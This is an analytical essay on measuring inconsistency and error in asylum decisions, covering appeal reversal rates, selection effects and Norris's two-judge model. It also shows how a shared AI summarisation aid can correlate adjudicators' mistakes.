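Inconsistency can also rise when decisions improve. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Their inconsistency is zero and their error rate is 100 per cent. A third judge then joins who is always right. Two of the three possible pairs now disagree about every case, so inconsistency rises to 67 per cent. If the three judges share the work equally, the error rate falls to 67 per cent. If exactly half the claims deserve asylum, all three judges have a grant rate of 50 per cent, so a table of grant rates would not show the first two judges' errors or the third judge's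 disagreement with them.

Evidence about how several judges would decide the same claim would narrow the ranges. Researchers can ask judges to decide the same written files, but critics object that this exercise has no advocates arguing each side and no real person affected by the result. Judges on appeal panels decide real cases together, but they discuss the cases before voting, and the appeals they hear may differ from the rest of the caseload.

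### Is consistency worth having for its own sake?

An aid that made judges agree more often might still do some good, even if it didn't make them right more often. Schoenholtz and colleagues quote Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the judge's personality. In *Lucky in Your Judge*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2008) gives three reasons why people feel this way. First, people can't plan their lives if they can't tell which rule a court will apply to them. Second, a court shouldn't impose a serious loss without a good reason, and the chance assignment of a judge isn't one. Third, courts owe similar treatment to people in similar positions.

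Predictability probably matters less in asylum than in commerce, where strangers rely on settled rules to deal with one another. People fleeing persecution seldom plan their journey around a court's grant rate. Waldron also denies that a lottery becomes acceptable when its results can be predicted. A lawyer who looks up the assigned judge's record can tell a client the odds, but the outcome still depends on which judge was assigned, which has no bearing on the claim.

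The unfairness remains even when judges are careful. In one of Waldron's examples, a judge sentences a forger to 15 years and would have given an armed robber 30. Another sentences an armed robber to 10 years and would have given a forger 5. Both judges reasoned conscientiously and consider robbery the more serious crime, yet the forger serves longer than the robber. Waldron concludes that only a common standard would prevent this, whether it comes from the same judge or panel passing every sentence or from binding guidelines.

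In English asylum law, the tribunal already issues country guidance decisions on conditions in particular countries, which other asylum judges are expected to follow. A legal text from the Legal Action Group cites a Court of Appeal case, *Shirazi*, that treated these decisions as a matter of consistency. An AI aid could also act as a common standard. But while a claimant's lawyer can read a country guidance decision and argue that it is wrong or out of date, they would find it much harder to challenge what a language model has left out of an interview transcript.

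In *Luck in the Courts*, Mautner (2008) proposes a different standard, that each decision should resemble, as far as possible, the one a majority of all the judges would reach. If 60 per cent of judges would acquit a defendant, a single randomly chosen judge has a 60 per cent chance of acquitting. A majority of three acquits about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of five about 68 per cent, and the full bench always. Larger panels do remove luck, but if the 60 per cent are mistaken, moving from one judge to the full bench raises the chance of a wrong decision from 60 to 100 per cent. An AI aid that nudged every judge towards the majority view would have the same effect, at far lower cost than a larger panel.

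Mautner also describes a ruling by the American judge Richard Posner that can support the opposite conclusion. Thousands of people wanted to sue a manufacturer over blood products contaminated with the AIDS virus. Twelve of the thirteen courts that had heard such claims had rejected them. Posner refused to combine the remaining claims into one class action, partly because a single jury could then have decided the future of an industry. Mautner reads this as a way of reducing the role of luck, since many juries are more representative than one. But separate trials would also have produced inconsistent verdicts, and Posner preferred that to letting one verdict that might be wrong decide every claim. An AI aid that shapes every asylum decision creates the same risk, because one error in it could affect all the cases.

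Some philosophers doubt that unequal treatment is a wrong in its own right. Chaim Gans, whom Waldron discusses, holds that a person can complain of being treated differently only if the treatment was itself unjust. Joel Feinberg thought that failing to give people what they are due tends to be worse than giving them less than others got. Suppose, for example, that two refugees with identical, valid claims go before different judges, and only one is granted protection. Refusing both would treat them equally, but it would endanger the one who had been protected without helping the other.

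Waldron replies that this assumes everyone can see what justice requires. Where people disagree about it in good faith, as they do about how much doubt a claimant should have to dispel, treating similar claimants alike has value even if the disagreement is never settled. His reply is convincing for claims that conscientious judges could decide either way. It does not apply when an agency's judges have all relied on the same false statement about a claimant's country, because nobody in good faith defends a decision based on a statement they know is false.

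In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a response to *Refugee Roulette*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky asked whether the asylum system could achieve substantial consistency without giving up too much. He concluded that we must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse", as Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reports. He feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by reining in adjudicators, perhaps by firing those whom officials considered outliers, and that this would damage what independence adjudicators had left.

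Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, explains why the danger is greater inside an agency than in an ordinary court. Agency adjudicators usually work for a party with an interest in the result, and the supervision that makes their decisions consistent can also be used to steer them. Whoever chooses an AI aid's sources and instructions can influence every decision at once without overruling, disciplining or dismissing the judges, who keep their formal freedom to decide.

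The choice between Legomsky and his critics depends largely on how many asylum cases have a right answer. According to Fischman, Legomsky expects only marginal improvements from better training and closer review, partly because he regards many cases as indeterminate. *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges* (Keith, Holmes and Miller 2013) gives good grounds for that view. It points to vague legal terms such as "persecution" and "well-founded fear", and notes that the government accused of persecution may block access to the evidence. It also found that judges' policy leanings were dominant in decisions from 1997 to 2004, although the law constrained judges to some extent.

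That finding weakens the case for tolerance. If the law leaves a claim open, a liberal judge can grant it and a conservative judge can refuse it without either making an error, but the claimant's safety then depends on the judge's politics. A common standard for such claims would be a gain, even if it were somewhat arbitrary. For claims with a right answer, agreement is worth having only if the judges agree on that answer. How much an agency should value agreement therefore depends on how many of its cases the law leaves open, and grant rates show very little about that. The New York figures are compatible with the law settling every case and an error rate of at least 20 per cent, or with the law leaving 84 per cent of cases open and no errors.

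## What does a reversal on appeal show?

An appeal produces a second decision on the same claim, which a comparison of grant rates does not provide. When a tribunal judge overturns a refusal, two adjudicators have disagreed about the same case, and the second decision legally prevails. The first adjudicator may still have been right, because reviewers make mistakes too. Reviewers also see only the decisions that somebody has challenged.

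### The reversal formula

Let e be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, s the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and f the chance that a reviewer overturns a right one. Out of 100 appeals, 100e concern wrong decisions, and reviewers overturn a share s of those. The other 100(1 − e) concern right decisions, and reviewers overturn a share f. The reversal rate R, counting cases sent back for a fresh decision and leaving out withdrawn appeals, is therefore:

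R = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 30 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong, and that reviewers overturn 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. An agency then gives caseworkers and reviewers the same AI aid. The aid's faulty summaries raise the share of wrong decisions to 40 per cent, and reviewers, who read the same summaries, overturn only 40 per cent of the wrong ones.

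| Per 100 appeals | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 21 | 16 |
| Right decisions overturned | 7 | 6 |
| Reversal rate | 28% | 22% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 9 | 24 |

The reversal rate has dropped by six percentage points, while the number of people who are wrongly refused and stay refused after appeal has almost tripled. An analyst who assumed that the reviewers had not changed would put the old values of s and f into the rearranged formula, e = (R − f) ÷ (s − f), and conclude from the reversal rate of 22 per cent that 20 per cent of appealed decisions are wrong. The analyst would report that errors had fallen by a third, when they had risen by a third.

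The reversal rate can mislead even if reviewers decline less than this. If e is 40 per cent and f is 10 per cent, R falls below its old level whenever s is below 55 per cent.

Each extra percentage point of error raises the reversal rate R by s − f percentage points, which is 0.6 before the aid and 0.3 afterwards. If reviewers overturned right and wrong decisions equally often, R would not depend on errors. A reversal rate by itself puts no limit on e, because a rate of 28 per cent could come from an agency that makes no mistakes and reviewers who overturn 28 per cent of its correct decisions. We can conclude that at least 28 per cent of the appealed decisions were wrong only if reviewers never overturn a right decision.

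### Who appeals

In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal doesn't review caseworkers' grants of asylum, because successful claimants have no reason to appeal and the Home Office doesn't appeal against its own staff's decisions. The tribunal's reversal rate therefore doesn't measure wrongful grants. If an AI aid led caseworkers to grant every doubtful claim, wrongful refusals and reversals might both fall, and the appeal figures wouldn't show the extra wrongful grants. In the United States, the government can appeal when an immigration judge grants asylum, so the Board of Immigration Appeals does review some grants.

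Refused claimants don't all appeal either, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, and let a and b be the chances that a wrongly and a rightly refused person appeals. Then:

e = w × a ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Suppose 20 per cent of refusals are wrong, and 80 per cent of people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 40 per cent of those rightly refused. A third of appealed decisions are then wrong, and with the reviewers from the first example, the reversal rate is 30 per cent. Now suppose an AI aid drafts refusal letters so persuasive that only 40 per cent of those wrongly refused appeal. The share of appealed decisions that are wrong drops to 20 per cent and the reversal rate to 22 per cent, although caseworkers have refused the same people.

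Some people have no right to appeal. When Canada opened its Refugee Appeal Division in 2012, it excluded several groups of refused claimants (Rehaag and Grant, 2015, *Unappealing*). One group was people whose claims the first adjudicator had found to have no credible basis. If that finding was wrong, the mistake did not appear in the appeal division's statistics, because the claimant could not appeal there.

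The best evidence on selection comes from the American immigration courts. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, tracked judges' decisions in more than two million cases between the early 1990s and 2014, excluding those of people the government had detained. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board of Immigration Appeals was no more likely to reverse them, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). If the Board had been correcting harshness, it should have reversed the harsher judges more often.

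Hausman found that the harsher judges were also less patient. In some courts, getting an impatient judge meant that a case ended months or even years sooner. Lawyers cost thousands of dollars, and people need time to raise the money or find someone cheaper. Those who lose quickly often never find a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. An invented example shows how two very different judges can then end up with the same reversal rate:

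| | Patient judge | Impatient judge |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 500 | 800 |
| People wrongly refused | 100 | 300 |
| People who find a lawyer and appeal | 300 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused people among them | 75 | 50 |
| Share of appealed decisions that are wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Wrongly refused people who never appeal | 25 | 250 |

If the Board treats both judges' appeals alike, it will reverse the same share of each judge's appealed decisions. But three-quarters of the people wronged by the patient judge get a chance of correction on appeal, compared with only a sixth of those wronged by the impatient judge. An AI aid that helped a court finish cases faster could have a similar effect, unless claimants also found lawyers faster.

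Hausman's most ambitious proposal is for the government to pay for lawyers. He also suggests that the Board review a random sample of cases in addition to the appeals, and notes that the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council already does this with benefit decisions. Random review would be especially useful for testing an AI aid. If the sample included grants, e would become the error rate among all decisions, and neither fees nor lawyers would affect it. But reviewers could still make the same mistakes as the adjudicators.

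Fees also affect who appeals. An appeal to the Board costs $900, according to the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026), an advocacy organisation that opposed the government's new appeal rules. The rules, issued in February 2026, would have cut the deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10, but a federal court set that change aside in March. The Brennan Center counted nearly 100,000 appeals to the Board in the year to September 2025. If the fee deters people with strong and weak cases equally, the number of appeals will fall and the reversal rate will stay the same. If it mainly deters people with little money and no lawyer, the rate could rise or fall, depending on how strong their cases are.

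### Appeals that end before a judge decides them

The reversal rate depends heavily on which appeals the agency counts. In Britain, the immigration chamber disposed of 17,000 appeals of all types in April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Judges decided only 45 per cent of them. Another 29 per cent were withdrawn, and 9 per cent were invalid or late. The chamber struck out the remaining 17 per cent because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier.

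Judges allowed 39 per cent of the asylum and protection appeals they decided, close to the 2025 average of 39.5 per cent in the Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice*. Across all types of case, they allowed 38 per cent of the about 7,500 appeals they decided. Those successes make up 17 per cent of the 17,000 disposals. Both percentages are correct, but an agency could make its reversal rate look better by reporting successes as a share of all disposals instead of decided appeals.

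Withdrawals are hard to interpret because the claimant may have given up, or the Home Office may have agreed to reconsider the refusal. The Refugee Council, a charity, tried to include these reconsiderations in its analysis of figures to the end of 2025. It found that 36 per cent of decided appeals succeeded, or 66 per cent with reconsiderations included, according to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (2026).

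The 66 per cent figure needs some caution and is not directly comparable with the tribunal's 39 per cent. If each reconsideration counts as one more case and one more success, raising the rate from 36 to 66 per cent takes about 88 reconsiderations for every 100 decided appeals. In April to June 2026 the chamber recorded only about 64 withdrawals of any kind for every 100 decisions, though the ratio may have been higher for asylum appeals alone or in the earlier period.

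Concessions can lower the reversal rate at hearings even if first decisions stay the same. Suppose claimants appeal against 100 refusals, and judges would overturn 40. The Home Office reviews the files and concedes 25 of those 40 cases. Judges then hear the remaining 75 and overturn 15, so their reversal rate is 20 per cent instead of 40. An AI aid that helped government lawyers find indefensible refusals would spare claimants the wait for a hearing. But anyone who evaluated the aid only by hearing results would wrongly conclude that caseworkers were making better decisions.

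One way round this problem is to follow everyone who claimed asylum in a given year and compare their first outcomes with their latest ones. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) does this for main applicants, excluding withdrawn claims. For claims made between 2007 and 2022, the grant rate after appeals and reconsiderations was on average 20 percentage points higher than at the initial decision, with the difference ranging from 8 to 29 points depending on the year. These figures include concessions and measure successful challenges against all initial decisions, not only the contested ones. They are still not an error rate, because claimants may have produced new evidence or conditions in their countries may have changed.

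Reversal rates also lag behind the decisions under appeal. Asylum appeals that ended in April to June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average, so a typical one began around the end of 2024. The Home Office had piloted its AI tools by then but did not roll them out widely until 2025. The latest reversal rate therefore mostly covers refusals made before the rollout, so it can't show whether the tools improved decisions.

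The delay will also change. Since 12 August 2026, the tribunal has generally had to decide certain appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, within 24 weeks, according to GMIAU's *The new 24-week timeframe for certain immigration and asylum appeals* (2026). Judges will soon be deciding these appellants' appeals against recent refusals alongside other people's appeals against much older ones. To judge an aid's effect, an agency should group appeals by the date of the original refusal and wait until most of each group has finished.

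### What reviewers look for

A British tribunal judge can hear the evidence afresh, including evidence the caseworker never had. An allowed appeal may therefore mean that the caseworker misjudged the file, or only that the claimant later obtained a medical report.

American Board members rely much more on the immigration judge's findings of fact. The Asylumist's *What Happens at the Board of Immigration Appeals?* explains that they reconsider questions of law for themselves, but that findings about credibility are harder for a claimant to challenge. If an AI aid causes mostly factual errors, such as a false contradiction between two parts of an interview, the Board will probably catch fewer of them than if they were legal errors. The reversal rate could then fall because factual errors had replaced legal ones.

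In Canada's Federal Court, judges ask whether the refugee board's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Norris gives the example of a letter containing a death threat, which the court would not normally consider as new evidence even if it suggested that the claimant was in danger. But a judge could overturn a refusal because the board member had ignored credible evidence of torture. If an AI summary leaves out such evidence, a lawyer may still win the case by comparing the decision with the transcript, but probably won't without a transcript or the time to read it.

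The court also overturns refusals for serious procedural failings, sometimes even when the judge believes that the claimant doesn't qualify as a refugee. If only wrong results count as errors, these reversals are part of f, the share of right decisions that reviewers overturn. An aid that reminded board members to raise every doubt with the claimant would prevent some of these reversals. R would fall and the process would be fairer, but the same people would receive asylum.

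Reviewers differ too. Among Federal Court judges, Norris reports approval rates of 7 per cent at the tenth percentile and 24 per cent at the ninetieth. The same range was much wider among the refugee board members who made the first decisions, from 15.8 to 82.1 per cent between 2006 and 2010. In the United States, asylum appeals vary considerably between the regional federal courts, according to *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*. Suppose that 30 per cent of the appealed decisions each reviewer receives are wrong. A strict reviewer who overturns 40 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones will have a reversal rate of 15.5 per cent. A generous reviewer who overturns 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 30 per cent of right ones will have a rate of 48 per cent. The difference between these rates comes entirely from the reviewers, because the first decisions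 were equally good.

A change in a reviewing body's membership can alter its reversal rate, which can be mistaken for a change in the decisions it reviews. The Asylumist reports that the Trump administration appointed six immigration judges with high denial rates to the Board of Immigration Appeals in 2019. In April 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to reduce the Board's size (see the response by the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, 2025). An evaluation of an AI aid that spanned either date would need to compare aided and unaided decisions reviewed by the same Board members.

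The default dismissals that begin on 17 December 2026 will affect the figures much more. Suppose the Board receives 1,000 appeals, 300 of them against wrong decisions. Under full review, with s at 70 per cent and f at 10 per cent, it overturns 280. Under the new procedure it agrees to hear 100 appeals, and it picks fairly well, so 60 of these are against wrong decisions. It overturns 46. The reversal rate falls from 28 per cent to 4.6 per cent if the Board counts every appeal, and rises to 46 per cent if it counts only those it heard.

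Either way, the number of corrected errors falls from 210 to 42. In a *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026) on the earlier version of the rule, former Board members wrote that they had caught thousands of significant errors because they read the full record and received written arguments from both sides.

### Internal accuracy scores and later reversals

Agencies that distrust reversal rates can check their own decisions instead. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over disability and other benefits, did so for nearly 15 years. It randomly picked 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of staff attorneys checked them for legal errors. When the attorneys found an error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

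Drafts were selected for the check at random, so this was a natural experiment in which any later difference between checked and unchecked drafts would have come from the check. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely.

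The Board nevertheless reported to Congress that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims overturned or sent back about three-quarters of them. Two of the researchers give these figures in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

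Selection could explain much of that contrast. Suppose the attorneys pass 940 of 1,000 decisions but miss errors in 30 of those 940. If the 30 veterans affected appeal along with 10 others, and the court reverses only the 30 wrong decisions, the reversal rate will be 75 per cent even though the Board's claimed accuracy of 94 per cent is only three points too high.

When the attorneys and the court examined the same decisions, the attorneys found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often. This comparison is more damaging because selection can't explain the difference. The attorneys were using a more lenient standard. Curda (2023), testifying for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that they looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". The attorneys could tell the judge about an error only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed, and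 the judge could ignore the advice.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the attorneys were supposed to correct errors and also produce a high accuracy score. Every error they recorded lowered the score. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, described the result as "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. An agency that tested an AI aid with its own quality scores would have the same conflict of interest if it had already announced that the aid was a success. (The Home Office's internal checks also find far fewer errors than the tribunal does, as the blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* points out.)

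The veterans' court's decisions aren't a clean measure of wrong results either. Over three recent fiscal years it sent back about 80 per cent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. In some cases the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agreed on this before a judge considered the appeal. A poorly explained refusal may still be correct, so an AI aid that drafted fuller explanations could sharply reduce the number of cases sent back without changing any veteran's benefits.

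GAO also recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide consistently. The Board disagreed, although it generally accepted the other three recommendations.

### How Norris used a second judge to check the first

Reversals are more informative when they reveal differences between the adjudicators who made the original decisions. Norris found that reversals by the Federal Court of Canada did this between 1995 and 2012, before the Refugee Appeal Division took over much of the court's refugee work. About 65 per cent of refused claimants asked the court to review their cases.

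The court worked in two stages. One judge read the written arguments and decided whether the claimant had an arguable case. If so, a judge held a full hearing and decided whether the refugee board's refusal should stand. The court assigned judges to both stages roughly at random, so a different judge usually held the hearing.

Suppose two first-stage judges each approve 12 claims in 100. At the full hearings, 7 of the first judge's 12 claimants win, but only 3 of the second judge's. Random assignment gave both judges the same mix of claims, and the same group of colleagues conducted the hearings, so the first judge must have been better at picking claims that other judges find strong. A judge who decided by tossing a weighted coin could also approve 12 per cent, but those claims would be no stronger than average.

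Norris turned this idea into a statistical model. Each claim has a strength, r, and each judge has a threshold. A judge misreads the strength of each claim by some random amount and approves the claim if the misread strength exceeds the threshold. A higher threshold makes a judge stricter, while larger misreadings make a judge less consistent. To estimate strictness and consistency, Norris also had to assume particular shapes for the distributions of strength and error.

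In Norris's 2017 estimates, two judges with equal approval rates would disagree about 13.2 per cent of claimants. The judges approved few claims, which limits how often they could disagree. Only the first judge would approve half of the disputed claimants, or 6.6 per cent of all claimants. Norris calculates that this group makes up 57.6 per cent of that judge's approvals, which implies an approval rate of about 11.5 per cent. If both judges had picked claimants at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 20 per cent of the time, so they agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance.

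These inconsistencies kept many strong cases from reaching a hearing. Norris estimates that the court would have overturned 19.4 per cent of the refugee board's refusals if every claimant had received a full hearing, compared with the 6 per cent it actually overturned. The difference is about 7,700 families. The 19.4 per cent figure depends on the model, because nobody knows how the second judges would have decided the cases that the first judges stopped. A successful claimant usually went back to the refugee board for a fresh decision, so not all of these families would have received asylum.

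Two other results support the method. Norris surveyed refugee lawyers about the quality of the judges, and their opinions matched his estimates fairly closely. He also found that judges became much more consistent in their first year on the job and kept improving for at least ten years. Because new judges may become more consistent without an AI aid, an agency testing one on them would need to compare them with equally new judges who don't have it.

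### Why the two judges' errors must be independent

The second judge's decision is a useful check only if that judge doesn't tend to repeat the first judge's mistakes. Norris assumes that their errors are uncorrelated among claims of equal strength. The Federal Court suited this assumption unusually well because the first judge gave no written reasons, and the judges Norris interviewed said they rarely looked up who had approved a case. When the same judge handled both stages, Norris allowed the errors to be correlated.

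In an ordinary appeal, the reviewer usually starts with the first adjudicator's reasons. A reviewer who reads that a claimant contradicted herself about a date may look for the contradiction and find it, even if an interpreter's error caused it.

Norris also tested whether particular pairs of judges agreed more often than the model predicted, as they would if both favoured the same kinds of argument. He found no clear sign of this. But the test can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. Norris suggests thinking of a claim's strength as the judges' average view of its quality. If every judge wrongly believes that a country's police protect religious converts, the model will rate the converts' claims as weak.

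An AI aid used at both stages would cause the same problem. Without it, the two judges see the claim's true strength r plus their own separate errors. If both read the same summary, each sees r plus c plus a separate error, where c is the mistake in the summary. The model has no way to separate c from r. Suppose that true strength varies across claims with a variance of 1, that all the errors are independent of it and of one another, and that the summary halves the variance of each judge's own errors while adding a shared error:

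| | Full file | Shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true strength | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of shared error | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of each judge's own error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between the two judges' readings | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of each reading with true strength | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The correlation between the judges is their shared variance divided by the total variance, which is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 with the full file and 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 with the summary. Norris's method would show a large gain in consistency, and second judges would confirm more of the first judges' choices, even though each judge has a less accurate idea of which claimants need protection when using the summary.

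### Do appeal judges use AI summaries?

The evidence of AI use in British asylum cases, such as The Independent's report, concerns initial decisions by caseworkers. It is unclear whether tribunal judges, or their counterparts in the United States and Canada, also work from AI summaries.

An aid's mistakes can affect what a judge reads, even if the judge never uses the aid. If a search tool leads a caseworker to skip a question at the interview, the transcript will lack the answer. If a summary wrongly reports a contradiction, the caseworker may repeat it in the refusal letter, which the judge will read. The claimant's lawyer can correct the mistake, but the Home Office doesn't tell asylum seekers when it has used AI on their testimony, so the lawyer has no particular reason to suspect the summary.

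Researchers outside the Home Office can't yet measure how often this happens. There are no public figures on how many claims caseworkers decide with an AI aid, and without a record of which decisions those were, researchers can't compare reversal rates for aided and unaided decisions.

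## How does a shared AI aid make adjudicators err together?

Adjudicators made some of the same mistakes as each other long before they had AI, because they read the same country notes, took the same training and picked up the same beliefs about which stories sound true. An AI aid adds another shared influence by showing them all the same text or score while they decide.

### Four routes

Suppose an AI summary omits a woman's statement that the police came looking for her again after she fled. The caseworker, the supervisor and the government lawyer who later defends the refusal may all read it and conclude that the police have lost interest. People who skim a long transcript also miss facts, but not all the same ones. If three readers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a given fact, independently of one another, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.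 If all three instead rely on a summary that omits such a fact 5 per cent of the time, each reader's chance of missing it falls from 20 to 5 per cent, but the chance that all three miss it rises from 0.8 to 5 per cent, about six times as high.

A recommendation gives adjudicators a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting point, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Suppose three adjudicators would have rated a claim at 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. They see that the software rates it at 30, and each moves halfway towards that figure, to 40, 45 and 50. If a claim needs 50 to succeed, two of them now refuse a claim that all three would have granted.

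In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 participants, who guessed people's ages, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Participants answered, saw a machine's advice and answered again. The aids were equally accurate but made their mistakes on different questions. Participants were more willing to give up their own answer for aids that made mistakes on questions most people also got wrong. On those questions, the people who receive opposing advice are the minority who were right. Software trained on past asylum decisions might well make errors of this kind, since it would learn adjudicators' common mistakes. However, aids whose mistakes were less like people's disagreed with participants more often, so they changed more answers overall and improved accuracy slightly more.

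When adjudicators all use one policy source, its mistakes spread across adjudicators and cases. If a search tool relies on an outdated note and reports that converts can live safely in the capital, caseworkers may refuse converts who would be in danger there. If 1,000 claimants each face an independent 10 per cent risk of a mistake, about 100 of them will suffer one. If all 1,000 cases instead depend on a single note that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about all of them, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either none or 1,000. Official country notes carried this risk before AI. A chat assistant could add to it by giving caseworkers a short answer without the note's date or caveats.

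A model update can shift every adjudicator's decisions on the same day. If the new version treats inconsistent dates more severely, a claimant heard on Monday may lose even though someone with an identical case won the Friday before. Comparing adjudicators with one another wouldn't reveal the change, because their decisions all shifted together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study showing that even a more accurate update may make people perform worse, because they rely on it too much.

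### A model of reliance

Let u be the error an adjudicator would make alone, and v the error in the aid's answer. An adjudicator who gives the aid a weight w, between 0 and 1, makes the error:

(1 − w)u + wv

Each adjudicator has a different u, but v is the same for everyone. Suppose that all these errors are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1, so the aid is as accurate as a person. Multiplying an error by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the adjudicator's error variance becomes (1 − w)² + w². If w is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half of what it was without the aid.

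Two adjudicators' errors share only the term wv, so their covariance is w², or 0.25. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, up from zero.

Now average the judgments of n adjudicators. Their personal errors partly cancel, but the aid's error doesn't, because everyone has the same one:

variance of the average error = (1 − w)²/n + w²

For three adjudicators and w = 0.5, that is 0.083 + 0.25 = 0.333. Without the aid it was 1/3, so the panel has gained nothing, although each member has become more accurate. Larger panels do worse with the aid than without it:

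| Adjudicators | No aid | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The aid stops helping when the panel reaches n = 2/w − 1 members, the size at which the aided and unaided variances are equal. This is three members for w = 0.5 and seven for w = 0.25. The best weight for a panel of n is 1/(n + 1), which treats the aid as one more member with an equal vote. That weight is a half for an adjudicator working alone and a quarter for each member of a panel of three.

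Most asylum cases are decided by one person, so halving the variance is a gain. The panel result matters where an agency relies on several people to catch one another's mistakes, as with a supervisor, an appeal judge or a three-member panel of the Board of Immigration Appeals. That result also depends on the aid being no more accurate than a person. If the aid's error variance were 0.5 instead of 1, the average of three adjudicators would have a variance of 0.21, below 0.33.

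Disagreement between adjudicators falls faster than error does. The difference between two adjudicators' judgments is (1 − w)(u₁ − u₂), because both judgments include the aid's error, v, which cancels out. With w = 0.5, the mean squared difference falls by three-quarters, from 2 to 0.5, however inaccurate the aid is. If the aid's error variance were 3, each adjudicator would be no more accurate than before (0.25 + 0.75 = 1), but an agency that tracked disagreement would still see it fall by three-quarters.

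### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

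Suppose one candidate is a star and the others are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the star first 60 per cent of the time, and software does so 80 per cent of the time. A list that doesn't rank the star first ranks them below second. If both firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires the star unless both lists miss, so the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent. If both use the software, they share one list, so the chance is 80 per cent. But neither firm has a reason to give up the software alone. When both use it, each has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the star. A firm that went back to its recruiters while its rival kept the software would have only a 36 per cent chance.

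In hiring, one firm's choice removes a candidate from the pool, whereas a grant of asylum doesn't use up a place. The result therefore applies to asylum only as an argument for independent review, since an appeal judge with an independent view of the evidence is like the second firm with its own list. Even in hiring, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

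Even when the average error rate is acceptable, some people can lose every time. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular people get a bad result from every decision-maker they meet. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom all the decision-makers fail by the share expected if the failures were independent. If a caseworker and a judge each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of deserving claimants, and their errors are independent, both should refuse the same 4 per cent. If both refuse the same 12 per cent, the ratio is 3.

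In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks), and depended on how developers had adapted it. Two agencies that build on the same language model therefore won't necessarily fail the same claimants, but they would have to check whether they do.

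Adjudicators may also converge because correcting the software takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users who each want a particular output and must spend effort explaining it to the AI. Those with common preferences accept the default output, those with rarer ones explain what they want, and those with the rarest work alone. The researchers prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than users' preferences do. For example, if the AI minimises squared error, its best response to a request is the average of what everyone who would make that request wants, and these averages vary less than individual preferences. If developers train the next model on these outputs, variety can shrink further with each generation.

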